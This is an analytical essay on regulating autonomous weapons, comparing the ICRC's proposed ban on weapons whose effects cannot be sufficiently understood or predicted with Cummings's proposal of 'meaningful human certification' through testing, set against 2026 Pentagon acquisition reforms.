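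The Pentagon's changes in 2026 have mostly aimed at speed. In July, Hegseth created a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). In September, he announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, meant to address an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with technology (Oliverio, 2026, *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*). By November, he had also issued guidance to reform the lengthy approvals for counter-drone weapons (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

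Faster approval need not mean worse testing. Paperwork can take months without revealing any faults, and the delay can keep a gun that could have stopped a drone attack out of use. But the department is trying to buy more autonomous weapons, more quickly, after ordering deep cuts to its independent testing office. Automated tests could make up for some of the lost software testing, but they could not replace the people who judge whether the tests resemble war.

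### The Red Cross call for a ban

The ICRC (2022) recommends that states prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used in such a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects, instead of relying on testing to gain confidence in them. It recommends this particularly because of the weapons' indiscriminate effects.

The ICRC is concerned about weapons whose functioning and effects become unpredictable because of AI. In August 2026 the ICRC's Laurent Gisel described these as weapons whose operators cannot adequately anticipate the effects of using force, according to Al-Monitor (2026). By contrast, the ICRC notes that existing missile defences on warships generally work in controlled environments against clearly defined military objects.

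The proposed ban covers how people use a weapon as well as its design, so the same drone could be lawful in one place and unlawful in another. Its users may be able to predict its effects well over a closed naval zone but badly over a town. This makes the ban more reasonable than it first sounds but harder to enforce, because an inspector could not identify a prohibited weapon by taking it apart.

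The word "sufficiently" is also open to dispute. When UNIDIR published Holland Michel's study, its *Mystery Machines* (2020) acknowledged that it was unclear how to measure or enforce appropriate levels of predictability and understandability. One state could call its weapon predictable after 3,000 trials without a failure, while another could say that 30,000 were needed.

The UN experts' July 2026 draft avoided part of this problem by prohibiting the use of weapons whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, a rule the ICRC (2026) supported. A neural network that nobody could explain might comply with this rule if its effects were well known and tightly limited. It would have more trouble meeting the draft's separate requirement that weapons be explainable, which the experts later dropped.

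### Certification instead of control

Cummings would allow such a network if it performed well enough. In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she proposed replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification", the idea that Heller later took up. She thinks people exercise very little meaningful control when they are under fire, short of time and overwhelmed with information, and that they do better when they decide in advance what to attack and under which conditions.

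She gives the example of two American F-15 pilots who mistook two American Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi ones over northern Iraq in 1994 and shot them down, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots were in the loop, and so were controllers in a radar aircraft, one of whom had cleared the helicopters to enter the area. One investigation counted 130 contributing human errors.

Certification would have two layers. At the strategic layer, a senior person certifies that a target is legitimate and sets the conditions for attacking it. At the design layer, the developer proves through rigorous testing that the weapon can identify and engage that target better than people can in similar circumstances. Cummings thinks a Tomahawk cruise missile already meets this standard against fixed, well-mapped buildings. She does not think any weapon relying on machine learning meets it against moving targets,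 and says engineers do not yet know how to test such weapons for errors.

Cummings's own example of a fixed target shows how the strategic layer can fail. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, killing three journalists, because the CIA had supplied the wrong coordinates for the intended target, a warehouse about 500 yards away. A more accurate weapon would still have hit the embassy, because the coordinates were wrong. Cummings accepts that people make such mistakes but replies that it is at least clear who is accountable for them. Clear accountability helps the investigation afterwards, but it would not have prevented the deaths.

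The better-than-human standard is easier to test than it may appear. Suppose soldiers wrongly flag 0.2% of civilian vehicles and a machine's true rate is 0.1%. Testers could show the machine 12,800 civilian vehicles and pass it if it made no more than 17 mistakes. This machine would pass about nine times in ten, while one with the soldiers' error rate would pass about one time in 20. The army could run that test in a few days if it had the images. But the result would apply only to those vehicles, in those conditions, with that version of the software.

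For now, the ICRC and Cummings would reject many of the same weapons, such as a drone that uses machine learning to hunt for people or vehicles in a busy town. They would disagree about a future weapon that outperformed soldiers in every test but whose decisions nobody could explain. Cummings argues that if autonomous weapons proved superior, armies would be obliged to use them. The ICRC (2026) wants to prohibit weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain.

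Cummings has the better argument when conditions are close to those of the tests, because the people whose lives the weapon spares gain nothing from an explanation of how it works. When conditions change, the ICRC's concern becomes much more serious, since people who do not know why a weapon works cannot tell when it will stop working. A certificate could address this by listing the places, seasons and types of target it covers, and by expiring when the software or the enemy's tactics change. Enforcing it would then mean withdrawing a weapon during a war if its certificate expired.
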